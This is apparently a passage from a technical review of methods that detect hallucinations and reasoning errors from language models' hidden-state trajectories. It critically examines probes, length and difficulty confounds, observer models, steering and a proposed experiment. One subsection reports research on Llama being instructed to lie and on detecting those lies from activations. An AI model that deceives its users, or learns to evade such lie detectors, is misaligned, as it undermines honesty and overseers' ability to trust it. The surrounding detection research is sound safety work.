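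TaT would need two versions of this control, one that shuffles the layers within each token and one that shuffles the tokens. Word order helped Itkin's detector for ungrounded text even though the detector uses no layers of the model that wrote the text, so a benefit from token order would not be evidence of movement through the layers.

The later detector with three readers also suggests that the order of the layers isn't the main source of the signal. Its direction reader, which doesn't process the layers as a sequence, did much better by itself than the LSTM that reads displacements.

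### Familiar data and new data

The experiments on TaT and on the mean shift conflict less than they seem to. Lee and colleagues mostly measured performance on new examples from a familiar dataset, where one layer was nearly enough. TaT's advantage appeared on other benchmarks, where a one-layer probe is more likely to fail.

Lee and colleagues found a likely reason for such failures. The mean shift points in different directions in different datasets. The average cosine between these directions is about 0.12, which is higher than the 0.013 expected for random directions but still means they are nearly perpendicular. Probes that reached 0.931 on their own dataset averaged only 0.703 on another, even after adapting to 500 examples from it.

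They think each dataset contains a different type of hallucination, each with its own direction. To support this, they split TruthfulQA into two halves by question category and found a cosine of 0.849 between the halves' mean shifts. But both halves share the benchmark's format and its way of writing wrong answers. A direction that depends on such features would also be similar in both halves, so the test can't rule out an artefact.

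The direction also fails when the model writes its own answers. Lee and colleagues took the mean shift from TruthfulQA's supplied answers and used it to score 817 answers written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gave an AUROC of 0.477. On supplied answers, the mean shift alone had scored 0.815 for the base version of this model. The mean shift of the model's own answers was almost at right angles to that of the supplied answers. So the finding that one layer is enough applies to supplied answers, and it doesn't settle whether several layers would help when the model writes its own.

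The case for using several layers on new data is stronger than the case for subtracting them. Damirchi and colleagues hope that subtraction removes content specific to one dataset, which could help a detector do better on new data. In their comparison, however, displacements were clearly better after training on only one of the three training sets. PULSE's lengths and angles did better on new questions with both models, but the training questions were about medicine and the new ones about biology, which are fairly close.

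A detector that uses only one layer can also transfer well. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) present a detector that applies a small transformer to the hidden states of all the tokens at one intermediate layer. It shares its name with Hussain and Kantarcioglu's detector but doesn't use differences. They had three models answer questions from four datasets and used GPT-4o to judge whether the answers were correct.

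The transfer tests all used layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the detector was trained on one dataset and tested on another, most AUROCs were between 0.75 and 0.93, while the difference-based DRIFT averaged 0.50 across its transfers.

The two results aren't directly comparable. Bhatnagar and colleagues had about 5,800 to 31,000 labelled answers per dataset, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu had about 500 to 1,600. Three of Bhatnagar's four datasets also consist of short factual questions, so the questions differ less when a detector trained on one of these datasets is tested on another.

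Most of the transfer scores were still between 0.72 and 0.88 when the detector used only the question. The model hasn't written any of its answer at that point, so the detector can't be checking the answer or the reasoning behind it. It may be detecting questions the model is likely to get wrong.

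## Does the signal track a long chain of reasoning?

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, its hidden states form a path across the tokens of that reasoning as well as through the layers. Researchers use "reasoning trajectory" for either path or a mix of both, and many sample the token path only once per sentence or step.

The token axis is closer to real time, but the text also changes along it. Wrong answers are often longer than right ones, tend to be answers to harder questions, and are more common on some topics. Errors may also be rarer in an opening line that restates the question than in later steps. Any of these differences could separate the paths of right and wrong answers.

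### Where right and wrong solutions part

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) tracked the hidden state at each layer separately as it changed across tokens, taking one point per reasoning step. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve school word problems from GSM8K, prompting it to start each step with "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, and to put a marker before the final answer. They recorded the hidden state just before each step label and just before the final-answer marker.

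Linear probes could identify the upcoming step from a hidden state. This is unsurprising because the model needs the step number to write the next label, and the state before "Step 1" always follows the same closing words of the prompt. But the probes also worked on solutions written without the required format, with accuracies of 0.83 to 0.93 at the best layers, compared with 0.59 for probes trained on shuffled labels. Hidden states therefore contain information about position in the chain, which a correctness detector could use.

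The researchers then measured how far the final layer's state moved between markers.

| Movement between the states before | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 and Step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 |
| the second-last step and the last step | 79.9 | 75.7 |
| the last step and the answer marker | 115.0 | 101.6 |

Activations moved equally far in right and wrong solutions at first, but about 12% less in wrong ones just before the answer. The pattern also appeared among solutions with exactly four steps, so differences in length don't fully explain it.

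A linear classifier on the late states and movements predicted whether a solution was correct with an average AUROC of 0.83 across layers and 0.87 at the best layer. The 0.87 comes from a single random seed, and the average over three seeds was 0.85. Classifiers on the first two or three steps averaged 0.61 to 0.63. Predicting from the number of steps alone gave 0.65, and predicting from features of the output probabilities gave 0.77. After the researchers balanced the lengths of right and wrong solutions, the classifier still scored 0.85, so length doesn't explain its success.

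In a comparison over three seeds by Sun and colleagues, a classifier scored 0.859 using only the state before the answer marker and 0.853 when it also received the last movement. This doesn't support their conclusion that correctness shows in how the model reaches its final state, and not only in the state itself. By that point the model has usually worked out the result in its last step, so the classifier is closer to checking a finished solution than to predicting an error halfway through.

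### Pushing a path back on course

The researchers used the classifier to choose when to intervene. It flagged about 162 test questions (12.3%), 90 of which the model had answered wrong. Making the model write another step corrected 26 of those 90 answers but made 14 right answers wrong, a net gain of 0.9 percentage points in accuracy. The classifier helped mainly by limiting the harm from intervening. Adding "Wait, let me double check." to every solution lowered accuracy by 30.5 points, while adding it only to flagged solutions lowered it by 0.7.

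Their steering test used the path more directly:

1. Average the states of correct training solutions at each step to get an "ideal trajectory".
2. While the model solves a new problem, measure its distance from this ideal at every step, and add up the distances so far.
3. If either number passes a threshold, push the state towards the ideal.

Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on problems that took six steps and from 67.7% to 75.4% on those that took seven. It barely changed on problems with five steps or fewer. The percentages fit 171 six-step problems and 65 seven-step problems, which would mean 13 and 5 more right answers.

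It is also unclear what the push changed. The ideal trajectory comes from the final layer, and no later layer uses that layer's output. If the researchers applied the push there too, it could directly change only the next token, for example by making the model start another step instead of giving its answer. Pushes of equal size in random directions would be a useful control.

A simpler intervention shortened the reasoning by pushing states in the last five or middle five layers towards those that precede an answer, and lengthened it by pushing them away. Moderate pushes changed accuracy by only about 1%, while strong ones made the model repeat itself. So the model seems to use the information about its position in the chain, but this isn't evidence that it uses a signal of correctness.

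### Movement from token to token

Furuya and Tanimura combine both axes in a score called StALT (Spatiotemporal Amplitude of Latent Transition), which needs no training. Write a(t, l) for the distance between the states of neighbouring tokens at layer l, and b(t, l) for the distance a token's state moves from layer l − 1 to layer l. Each layer gets a weight that depends on b:

w(t, l) = e^b(t, l) / Σ e^b(t, k), summed over all layers k

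StALT is the weighted token-to-token distance, averaged over the answer:

StALT = 1/(T − 1) · Σ w(t, l) · a(t, l), summed over all layers and over tokens 2 to T

For example, with two tokens and two layers, if the second token's state moves by 1 at the first layer and 3 at the second, the weights are 0.12 and 0.88. If its distances from the previous token's state at those layers are 4 and 10, StALT is 0.12 × 4 + 0.88 × 10, or about 9.3. A plain average would be 7.

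In real models, the exponential gives nearly all the weight to one layer. Using only the layer with the largest movement changed the AUROC by at most 0.0003 in ten tests. Weighting all layers equally lowered it in all ten, so the choice of layer matters. But if the same layer has the largest movement for most tokens, StALT is little more than the distance between neighbouring tokens at that layer. Testing a version with one fixed layer would show whether movement through the layers contributes anything.

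Furuya and Tanimura also conclude that the signal lies mainly in how far the states move, not in how much they change direction, because the cosine similarity between neighbouring tokens scored well below 0.5. But similarity falls as direction changes more, so it would also score low if change of direction were a useful signal. With the sign reversed, cosine similarity scores 0.81 to 0.84 on GSM8K for the three Qwen3 models, the same range as StALT, though it does worse than StALT on the other reasoning datasets.

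Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalars*, use only the token axis, at the last layer. Their detector, TRACED, first uses labelled answers to find eight directions in which the movements of right and wrong reasoning differ most. Within those directions it computes two numbers:

- **Progress** is the straight-line distance between the first and last states, divided by the number of tokens. A path that goes four units straight ahead in four tokens has a progress of 1, and a path that returns to its start has a progress of 0.
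- **Instability** is the average curvature, which is high when the path turns sharply.

TRACED then fits a two-dimensional bell curve to the right answers and another to the wrong ones, and scores a new answer by comparing its probability under each. Right answers tended to have more progress and less curvature. Doubling every distance halves the curvature, although the paper describes the formula as scale-invariant. A low value may therefore partly reflect large movements between tokens, which StALT also measures.

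Across four models and six datasets, TRACED beat both rival hidden-state probes in 21 of 24 cases, but in ten of those its lead was less than 0.01 AUROC. Some test sets also seem to have been very small. On the MATH dataset with Qwen3-4B, six of the seven rival scores are multiples of 1/64, which is what a test set of eight right and eight wrong answers would produce. TRACED's lead there is 0.006, and in a test set that small, changing the order of one right answer and one wrong answer would shift the score by more than that.

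### How much of it is length?

Longer answers from reasoning models are more often wrong, so the number of tokens is a strong baseline. The table gives AUROCs averaged across models. Each cell gives StALT first, then a score that simply favours shorter answers.

| Dataset | Three Qwen3 reasoning models | Two other reasoning models | Two models not trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.66 / 0.73 | 0.57 / 0.60 |
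| MATH-500 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.66 / 0.69 | 0.55 / 0.72 |
| MMLU-Pro, science and mathematics | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.59 / 0.73 | 0.54 / 0.66 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.58 / 0.68 | 0.52 / 0.53 |
| MMLU-Pro, other subjects | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.58 / 0.69 | 0.45 / 0.60 |

StALT works best on the Qwen3 models, where Furuya and Tanimura first noticed the pattern, but even there it barely beats length. For the other model groups, length does better on every dataset. *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (Ding, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which measured both axes, also found that the internal signs of failed reasoning differ between model families.

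StALT looks better than output confidence. On the Qwen3 models, the entropy of the output probabilities scored 0.63 on MATH-500 and 0.69 on MMLU-Pro's science and mathematics questions. StALT also beat Chain-of-Embedding on these models. On MMLU-Pro's other subjects, such as law and history, which depend more on knowledge, entropy scored slightly higher than StALT, at 0.71.

StALT measures more than length. When the researchers grouped Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 answers by length, StALT still predicted correctness within the groups. That check covers only one model and one dataset, and length predicted correctness slightly better overall (0.71 against 0.69 for StALT). Comparing a classifier trained on length alone with one trained on both length and StALT would show how much StALT adds.

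TRACED's measure of progress depends on answer length because it divides the distance between the first and last states by the number of tokens, T. In Jiang and colleagues' fit, that distance grows roughly as T^0.82 for right answers and T^0.53 for wrong ones. Both grow more slowly than T, so progress falls as answers get longer. At ten times the length, it falls by about a third for right answers and by two-thirds for wrong ones.

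The TRACED paper tests its method separately on answers with up to four reasoning steps, five to eight, and more than eight. On DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, the AUROC stayed between 0.748 and 0.775, so the number of steps can't explain the whole result. But answers with the same number of steps can differ greatly in token count, and none of the seven methods TRACED was compared with uses length alone.

The same problem affects an experiment that used the score as a training reward. Adding the score to the usual reward raised the GSM8K accuracy of two small Qwen models by 3.4 and 4.3 points. A reward for shorter answers might have had a similar effect.

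### Difficulty, topic and format

None of these comparisons fully controls for question difficulty. Sun and colleagues generated one solution per question, so their right and wrong solutions always belong to different questions. Their weak early scores are some evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. The model has read the entire question before "Step 1", yet classifiers that used the state just before it together with the next state averaged only 0.61. However, these classifiers may have missed some of the signal, because they trained on thousands of raw coordinates, while the late-step classifier used a compressed version.

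StALT seems more likely to be tracking mainly how hard the model finds the question. On MATH-500, it reached an AUROC of 0.69 using only the first quarter of Qwen3-8B's answer, compared with 0.74 using the whole answer, so much of the signal is present long before the model finishes its solution. Furuya and Tanimura generated five answers to each question, and Jiang and colleagues ten. Both groups could therefore compare right and wrong answers to the same question, which would remove question difficulty as an explanation.

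A higher StALT doesn't always mean that an answer is more likely to be right. In further experiments on Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose as the prompt included more of a worked solution, while StALT fell among both right and wrong answers. Fine-tuning the model on solutions to the test problems also raised accuracy slightly and lowered StALT. Furuya and Tanimura interpret the drop in StALT as a reduced need for internal reasoning. But the wording of the answers probably changed too, which can alter token-to-token distances without any change in reasoning.

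Topic and format matter too. The classifier that Sun and colleagues trained on GSM8K scored 0.87 there, 0.73 on MATH-500, and 0.64 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Its lowest score was 0.60, on GSM8K when the model could choose its own format. The dataset was the same, so topic and difficulty can't explain that drop. A classifier that only counts steps scored 0.65 on the original format, so the learned signal of correctness depends heavily on how the model lays out its reasoning.

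TRACED transferred better to a new dataset after Jiang and colleagues shifted its fitted curves to match that dataset's average values. Typical progress and curvature therefore vary with the topic, so a cut-off chosen for one topic may not suit another.

### Errors in a single step

A score for the whole chain can't show where an error occurs. PULSE, the medical detector from Zhao and colleagues, scores each reasoning step separately, using distances and angles measured across the model's layers. The researchers found large, irregular changes in the middle and late layers, which they call "volatility", more often in steps with factual errors.

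On biology questions answered by Qwen2.5-7B, distances alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, angles alone gave 0.687, and both together gave 0.727. A later check used the same trained detectors and 96% of the steps. In that check, PULSE's lead over ReProbe, which reads the hidden states themselves, shrank from 0.048 to 0.018. ReProbe also had the higher precision-recall score, which depends on how many of the flagged steps contain errors. This weakens the case that PULSE's measures of movement generalize to new data better than the hidden states do.

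A GPT model that could see the correct answer labelled the steps. It had to judge each step independently, so a valid inference from an earlier mistake didn't count as an error, but repeating a false claim did. Two graduate students checked every chain with a wrong final answer and a sample of the others. They found that over 95% of the labels in that sample were correct. The students divided the work between them, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed.

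To control for complexity, Zhao and colleagues compared steps with similar numbers of tokens and line breaks. The difference in volatility remained, but they show it only as a plot of average paths and don't report an AUROC for the matched steps. Removing steps that contained words such as "might" or "unclear" barely changed PULSE's scores.

Neither check controls for a step's position in the chain. In the paper's worked example, the first four of seven steps restate the question and give general background, and the last three are wrong. The final step counts as an error because it repeats an earlier false claim. If many chains look like this, a detector could do well by recognizing late steps, or steps that make specific claims. A baseline that uses only each step's number and length would test this.

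PULSE seems useful for deciding when to look something up. On 1,511 clinical cases from the medical journal JAMA, Qwen2.5-7B answered 50.3% correctly without searching. Searching at random steps raised accuracy to 55.3%, and searching at steps chosen by PULSE raised it to 58.8%, with about three searches per question in both cases. More than half of the gain therefore came from searching at all, not from PULSE's choice of when to search. The benefit also depended on what was searched. GPT-5.1 had written the searchable facts with access to the correct answers, although the researchers filtered out statements that gave an answer away. With public medical textbooks instead, PULSE lowered accuracy on 500 of the cases from 51.4% to 47.6%.

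### Shuffled sentences

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of order in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*. They followed states along the token axis, taking one from the same layer at the end of each sentence. A trained encoder compressed the states, and a statistical model sorted them into a few regimes. Each regime has its own linear rule that predicts the next state from the current one, and the sequence can stay in one regime for several sentences or switch to another.

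With the sentences in their original order, several regimes predicted the next state better than one linear rule for the whole text. Shuffling the sentences made the regimes much shorter and their predictions worse than the single rule's. So the order of the states contains information beyond the states themselves.

That information may not concern correctness. Neighbouring sentences in almost any coherent text share a topic, so shuffling the sentences of a recipe might have a similar effect. The test also predicts the next hidden state, not whether the answer is right. Because all the states come from one layer, the test can't show whether order matters across layers. In a separate analysis, Harrasse and colleagues kept only problems that both a base model and its reasoning-trained version had solved. The two models' regimes still differed, so the difference doesn't depend on one model giving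 more right answers.

The researchers also used a score based on the regimes to help find correct answers. They began several solutions, continued the most promising one, generated some fresh attempts, and then chose an answer from these. This beat a majority vote among ordinary solutions in 11 of 12 tests, with an average gain of 4.5 points across all 12. One part of the score is the share of sentences in regimes linked to wrong answers, which doesn't depend on the order of the regimes. Another part uses the transitions between regimes, but the overall gain doesn't show how much those transitions contribute.

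## Does the signal reveal how the answer was produced?

A detector can predict from hidden states whether an answer is correct even if those states don't show how the model reasoned. Similarly, a reader can spot a mistake in a newspaper article without knowing how the journalist came to make it. Yet much of the research on activation trajectories relies on the inference that if a detector succeeds, the hidden states must show how the model reasoned.

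A detector may succeed for at least three other reasons. It may respond to how plausible the text is, identify questions that are hard for the model, or detect a judgement that any capable model would form on reading the answer.

### Detectors that work on someone else's text

Observer models, which read text they did not write, provide the strongest challenge to the inference. The challenge dates to 2023, when CH-Wang and colleagues had Llama-2-13B write summaries, dialogue replies and restaurant descriptions. They then ran these texts through the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2, which had not written them, and trained probes on those models' hidden states. Hallucination detection did not differ significantly between model sizes.

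O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, built a detector around this idea. GPT-4.1-mini wrote summary sentences for news articles, some faithful and some with an invented detail. Gemma-2-9B read each article and sentence, and a linear probe classified the sentence as faithful or hallucinated from the hidden state at its final full stop. The probe reached F1 scores of 0.99 and 0.97 on two news datasets, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated sentences that the probe flags.

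These scores may be too optimistic, because GPT-4.1-mini generated the errors on request. The probe scored lower on ContraTales, a set of stories whose last sentence may contradict an earlier fact, as when a bald man goes for a haircut. Its score was 0.75 with Gemma-2-9B and 0.84 with the 27B version. If half the endings are contradictory, labelling every ending as a hallucination would score 0.67.

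*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) used more natural text, the human-labelled responses in RAGTruth. Four observer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters read each source, question and response. The researchers averaged the hidden states over the response's tokens at one middle layer, reduced the average to 512 numbers and trained a linear classifier on 15,090 responses. The AUROC on 2,700 other responses was between 0.879 and 0.894. This supports the suspicion that Hussain and Kantarcioglu's detector, which scored 0.47 on RAGTruth, had too little training data.

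As in other RAGTruth tests, mixing writers and tasks raised the scores. For the largest observer, the average score fell from 0.894 to 0.857 when the researchers scored each writer's responses separately. Leaving a writer out of training made almost no difference, so the probe did not need examples of that writer's style. Comparing only responses of similar length lowered the pooled score to 0.881.

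The same observers did much worse when the researchers asked them whether the response contained anything unsupported, with AUROCs between 0.418 and 0.728. Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that the hidden state contains information missing from the observers' answers. But the probe was trained on thousands of labelled responses, while the question was a single untuned prompt, so a better prompt or some training might narrow the gap.

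These detectors can only be judging the text, and they don't need a trajectory to do it well, since each uses a single layer.

### What the writer might still add

Even if an observer succeeds, the writer's hidden states may contain a trace of how the model produced the text, along with the same judgement of it. Researchers have to compare the writer and the observer on the same responses to find out, which Rathmayr and colleagues did not do.

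In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) compared the hidden states of the model that wrote a text with those of another model that read it, to see which better identified the first token of each hallucinated passage. The reader's hidden states matched or beat the writer's, even when the reader was the smaller model. However, the study used only one pair of models, and the test set had only 57 of these first tokens.

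Larger tests have found a small advantage for a model's own states on some tasks. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model reading the same question. The other model's states usually worked about as well. This could be because the models tend to succeed on the same questions. They agreed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical questions.

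The researchers therefore looked separately at questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. A model's own states now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but none in mathematics. The factual advantage may be inflated, because a probe that picks up the other model's chances of success will make the wrong prediction on these questions. Even so, the result suggests that hidden states contain some information specific to each model. Since the probes used only the question, that information may concern whether the model has stored the relevant fact rather than how it reasons.

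A model that rereads its own answer after the same prompt computes the same hidden states as when it wrote the answer, so choosing a word affects later states only through the word itself. Any further trace of how the answer was produced must come from something an outside reader lacks, such as the writer's weights or a part of the prompt that the reader doesn't see.

### Hard questions and visible clues

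*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) controls for difficulty by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. The model it studies runs its 48 layers four times for every token. Kirin averaged hidden states over the question and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and used only answers that had not stated a conclusion by then. On logic puzzles, a probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its chosen tokens.

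Much of that signal may reflect how difficult the puzzles are. On 1,164 further puzzles, the model's confidence and a few simple facts about the question predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did. However, in a test of 73 pairs, each with a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe ranked the right answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Visible clues in the text may explain the part of the signal that difficulty does not. Kirin trained a language model to read the same 48 tokens, and it did about as well as the probe, including on answers to the same puzzle. The opening words therefore seem to contain enough information to make the same prediction.

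That result weakens a stronger claim by Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used the first step of Qwen2.5-3B's mathematical solutions to predict whether the final answer would be wrong. Predictions from the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.79, and predictions from word counts had an AUROC of 0.59. They interpret the gap as evidence of knowledge that the model conceals. But a word-count classifier can't follow an argument or check a calculation, so the written step may contain the information that the classifier missed.

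Yuan and colleagues also compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. For each model, sampling had produced both kinds on 13 to 24 problems. Wrong solutions had higher error scores on average in four models, though the difference was tiny in one. In a fifth model, trained for long reasoning, right solutions had slightly higher scores on average.

### Honest answers and lies

Researchers can also change the process deliberately. Yang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge factual statements and told it either to be honest or to lie. Sometimes the model gave the true answer even when told to lie, so its answers fell into three groups: honest answers, successful lies and failed lies.

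At each layer, the researchers measured the hidden state's position along three directions. One separates true statements from false ones, another separates the two instructions, and the third separates successful lies from failed ones. The paths began close together and diverged from about layer 9. A classifier given the positions from all layers identified the right group 90% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With new wordings of the instruction, its accuracy was 77%.

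In a failed lie, the model gives the same answer to a statement as when it is honest. Yet the paths of failed lies still resembled those of successful lies along the direction for the instruction. Hidden states can therefore distinguish failed lies from honest answers, which the answer alone cannot do.

However, the groups' prompts also differ. A classifier can identify the group from only the instruction the model received and whether it is about to answer truthfully. The last token's state could contain both facts without recording how the model got from the instruction to the answer. A classifier that uses activations from only one layer would be a useful comparison.

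The patterns partly carried over to role-play, where the model might act as a salesperson and nobody told it to lie. The classifier trained on explicit instructions was 68% accurate there, while one trained on role-play was 82% accurate. This is better evidence that the classifier detects more than the word "lie", although the prompt still included the model's role.

Ordinary mistakes looked different from instructed lies. On questions the model usually got wrong, true and false statements were less clearly separated, and the researchers found no stable direction whose rotation they could measure. A detector built on these paths might therefore recognize some instructed lies but miss the errors that most detectors in this field are meant to catch.

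### Forcing the answer

"Forced-completion probing" is Marín's name for the experiment that added right or wrong answers to 300 questions. For example, a question about calling an ambulance in the United States ends once with "911" and once with "999", the British number. For 52 "neutral" questions, neither answer is factually right or wrong.

The two answers' hidden states diverged most in the middle layers. In Llama-2-13B, the lowest cosine similarity between them was 0.49 for questions that depend on a specific fact and 0.59 for neutral ones. The divergence on neutral questions supports the suspicion that any two different words would produce much of the effect.

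Marín also converted the hidden state at each layer into output probabilities and compared those of the right and wrong words. After a wrong answer, the right word's share of their combined probability fell as low as 0.08 in the two largest models, which Marín calls "active suppression" of the truth. But after a right answer, its share rose to between 0.77 and 0.90. In both cases the word that the model has just read gets the larger share, possibly because a trace of it remains in the residual stream. A suitable control would be to feed the model each of two equally correct words, such as synonyms, and check whether each one "suppresses" the other.

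This design can't reveal how a model chooses an answer, because the computation is identical in both cases until the model is given the supplied word. Marín similarly writes that the results describe how models process answers and not how they choose between them.

### Different ways of writing about the same topic

*Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content*, a 2026 forum post, tries to separate how a model processes a topic from the content of its answer. Llama 3.2 3B explained everyday topics in five ways: linear, analogical, socratic, contrastive and dialectical. All the explanations had to be in ordinary paragraphs, so that headings and lists wouldn't give the method away. A classifier then had to identify the method from measurements of the model's internals, on topics that weren't in the classifier's training data.

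The classifier using internal measurements was right about 70% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But a classifier using word counts reached 68%, so most of the evidence was available in the text. The case for a separate signal depends mainly on the socratic explanations, and there were only 18 of them. The classifier using internal measurements identified about 12 of these (65%), the word-count classifier about 8 (45%), and Claude Opus 4.6, reading the texts without labels, about 5 (28%).

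In the post's best control, the system prompt contained the socratic instruction, but the user asked for a linear explanation. The classifier could not tell the results from ordinary linear explanations, which suggests that it wasn't just detecting the instruction. But the texts were also linear, so this result doesn't show that the classifier detects something absent from the text. A commenter objected that a classifier trained to distinguish prompts can't by itself isolate a signal that is independent of meaning.

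In a later analysis, the author first trained a small network to group explanations by method. Accuracy on new topics was then 78% for the internal measurements, 48% for a standard text embedding and 14% for word counts. This is better evidence, but a language model trained on the texts would be a much stronger baseline. The experiment also provides little evidence about activation trajectories, because the useful measurements described attention and the model's stored keys and values, and adding a summary of the residual stream made the results worse.

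A simple extra test would be to feed the finished explanations back into Llama 3.2 3B without the original instructions and repeat the measurements. If the classifier still worked, its evidence would have to be in the text.

### The same answer from different sources

In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) kept the wording of the question and the answer fixed. For instance, they asked a model for the capital of France after showing it either a document that named Paris or an irrelevant sentence, and it answered "Paris" both times. When they asked where the answer had come from, the model named the document in the first case and its own knowledge in the second.

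As a model processes a text, it computes two vectors, a key and a value, from each token's hidden state at each layer. The program stores these vectors, and later tokens use them through attention. The researchers swapped the stored vectors for the question and answer between the two runs, then asked the model about the source. The model's report switched in every eligible case, across four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Removing or replacing the document's vectors just before asking never changed the report.

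This is the strongest evidence that the writer's states contain a trace of the process, because a reader who saw only the question and answer could not know which document came before them. But the trace may be limited. The model could already use the document when it processed the question, so the stored vectors might record only that a supporting document was available, even if the model answered from memory. Afendulev and colleagues say that their experiments don't distinguish between the document being available and the model using it. They also swapped all the layers together, so the results don't show whether the order of the layers matters.

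In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) tried to control whether a model took a name from memory or from the passage it was given. They first tested which names from Wikipedia passages the model could recall. They then removed the known names from their passages, so the model had to recall them, and left the unknown ones in place for it to copy. A probe on the hidden states distinguished recall from copying with an F1 of up to 0.96, while classifiers that used only the words of the passage scored 0.65 to 0.68.

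Knowing the source of each answer is a real advance, but the comparison leaves the probe an easy cue. The answer appears in the prompt only in the copying cases, so a program that searched the prompt for the answer would separate them from the recall cases almost perfectly. The names also differ in how familiar they are to the model, so the probe might be detecting familiarity.

*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) compares a model's hidden states for documents that were and were not in its training data. It warns that such differences between groups don't show which source the model used for any single answer. It calls for examples whose source is known, and for interventions on the model.

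### What steering can establish

Steering is one such intervention, used in the earlier tests along the mean shift and reasoning paths. A consistent change in the output shows that the added vector can influence the output, but doesn't show what the vector represents or whether the model normally relies on it.

The observer study by O'Neill and colleagues illustrates the difference. They added their hallucination direction to Gemma-2-2B's hidden states as it began to summarize news articles. When they pushed strongly towards hallucination, 86% of the summaries contained a hallucination and fewer than 5% were repetitive. When they pushed equally strongly the other way, 35% contained a hallucination, but 84% were repetitive. In a separate test on ordinary text, the passages with the lowest hallucination scores also tended to be repetitive. The direction might therefore represent whether wording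 is new or repeated, and the hallucination rate might have fallen because the model has fewer chances to invent something when it repeats itself.

Failed attempts to steer the model are also hard to interpret. Yuan and colleagues subtracted their error direction during generation, which raised accuracy by at most four percentage points. When they blended in hidden states from a correct solution, the smaller model's accuracy fell to zero. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic but not causal. However, the inserted states came from a different text, and that mismatch alone could have disrupted the model. Kirin's attempts to improve answers also failed, but Kirin limits the conclusion to the methods and strengths tested.

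More careful interventions can narrow down the explanation. Yang and colleagues replaced the outputs of a few attention heads (separate units within an attention block) in honest runs with the same heads' average outputs from lying runs. The model's answers shifted towards lies, and the true-false direction rotated. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the lie and the rotation have a common cause. This leaves open whether the rotation itself produces the lie.

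Afendulev and colleagues found directions in the stored vectors that separate the two sources. Copying only the components along those directions was nearly enough to change the model's report, and holding them fixed during a full swap nearly prevented the change. In two models, pushes along the directions in the stored values reversed at least 98.9% of reports, while random pushes of equal size reversed at most 1.1%. Applying the same pushes while the model was answering also changed which source supplied the answer, though less reliably. This last result is the closest link so far between a trace in the hidden states and the process that produced an answer.

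### A decisive experiment

A decisive experiment would have a model reach the same answer by different known methods, with nothing in the text to show which one it used. Multiplication would suit this because a model can either recall a product or calculate it. Researchers could randomly split a set of problems in half and train two copies of the same model to memorize different halves.

| | First half of the problems | Second half |
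|---|---|---|
| Copy A | recalls the answer | calculates it |
| Copy B | calculates it | recalls the answer |

Each copy would also see the other half of the problems during training, but paired with an unrelated task, such as counting the digits. Otherwise a detector could succeed by recognizing which problems the copy had seen before. The analysis would include only problems that both copies answer correctly and with only the number.

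Every problem would then appear once under each route with the same prompt and answer, so wording, length and difficulty would be identical. Each copy would use both routes, so recognizing the copy wouldn't help either. An observer would receive the same text for both labels, so its AUROC would have to be 0.5.

The researchers would still need to confirm whether each copy recalls or calculates its answers. They could do this by teaching each copy false answers to a few extra problems. A copy that relies on memory should give the false answer, and one that calculates should give the right one. Cases where a copy has memorized a false answer but still calculates the right one would be especially useful, because a detector that labelled them as recall would be detecting that a memory exists, not that the model used it.

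To test whether the path itself carries information about how the model reached its answer, the researchers would compare three detectors on new problems and newly trained copies of the model. One detector would receive activations from the best single layer, another from a set of layers without their order, and the third from the layers in order. The comparison would show that the path carries this information only if the third detector performed best.
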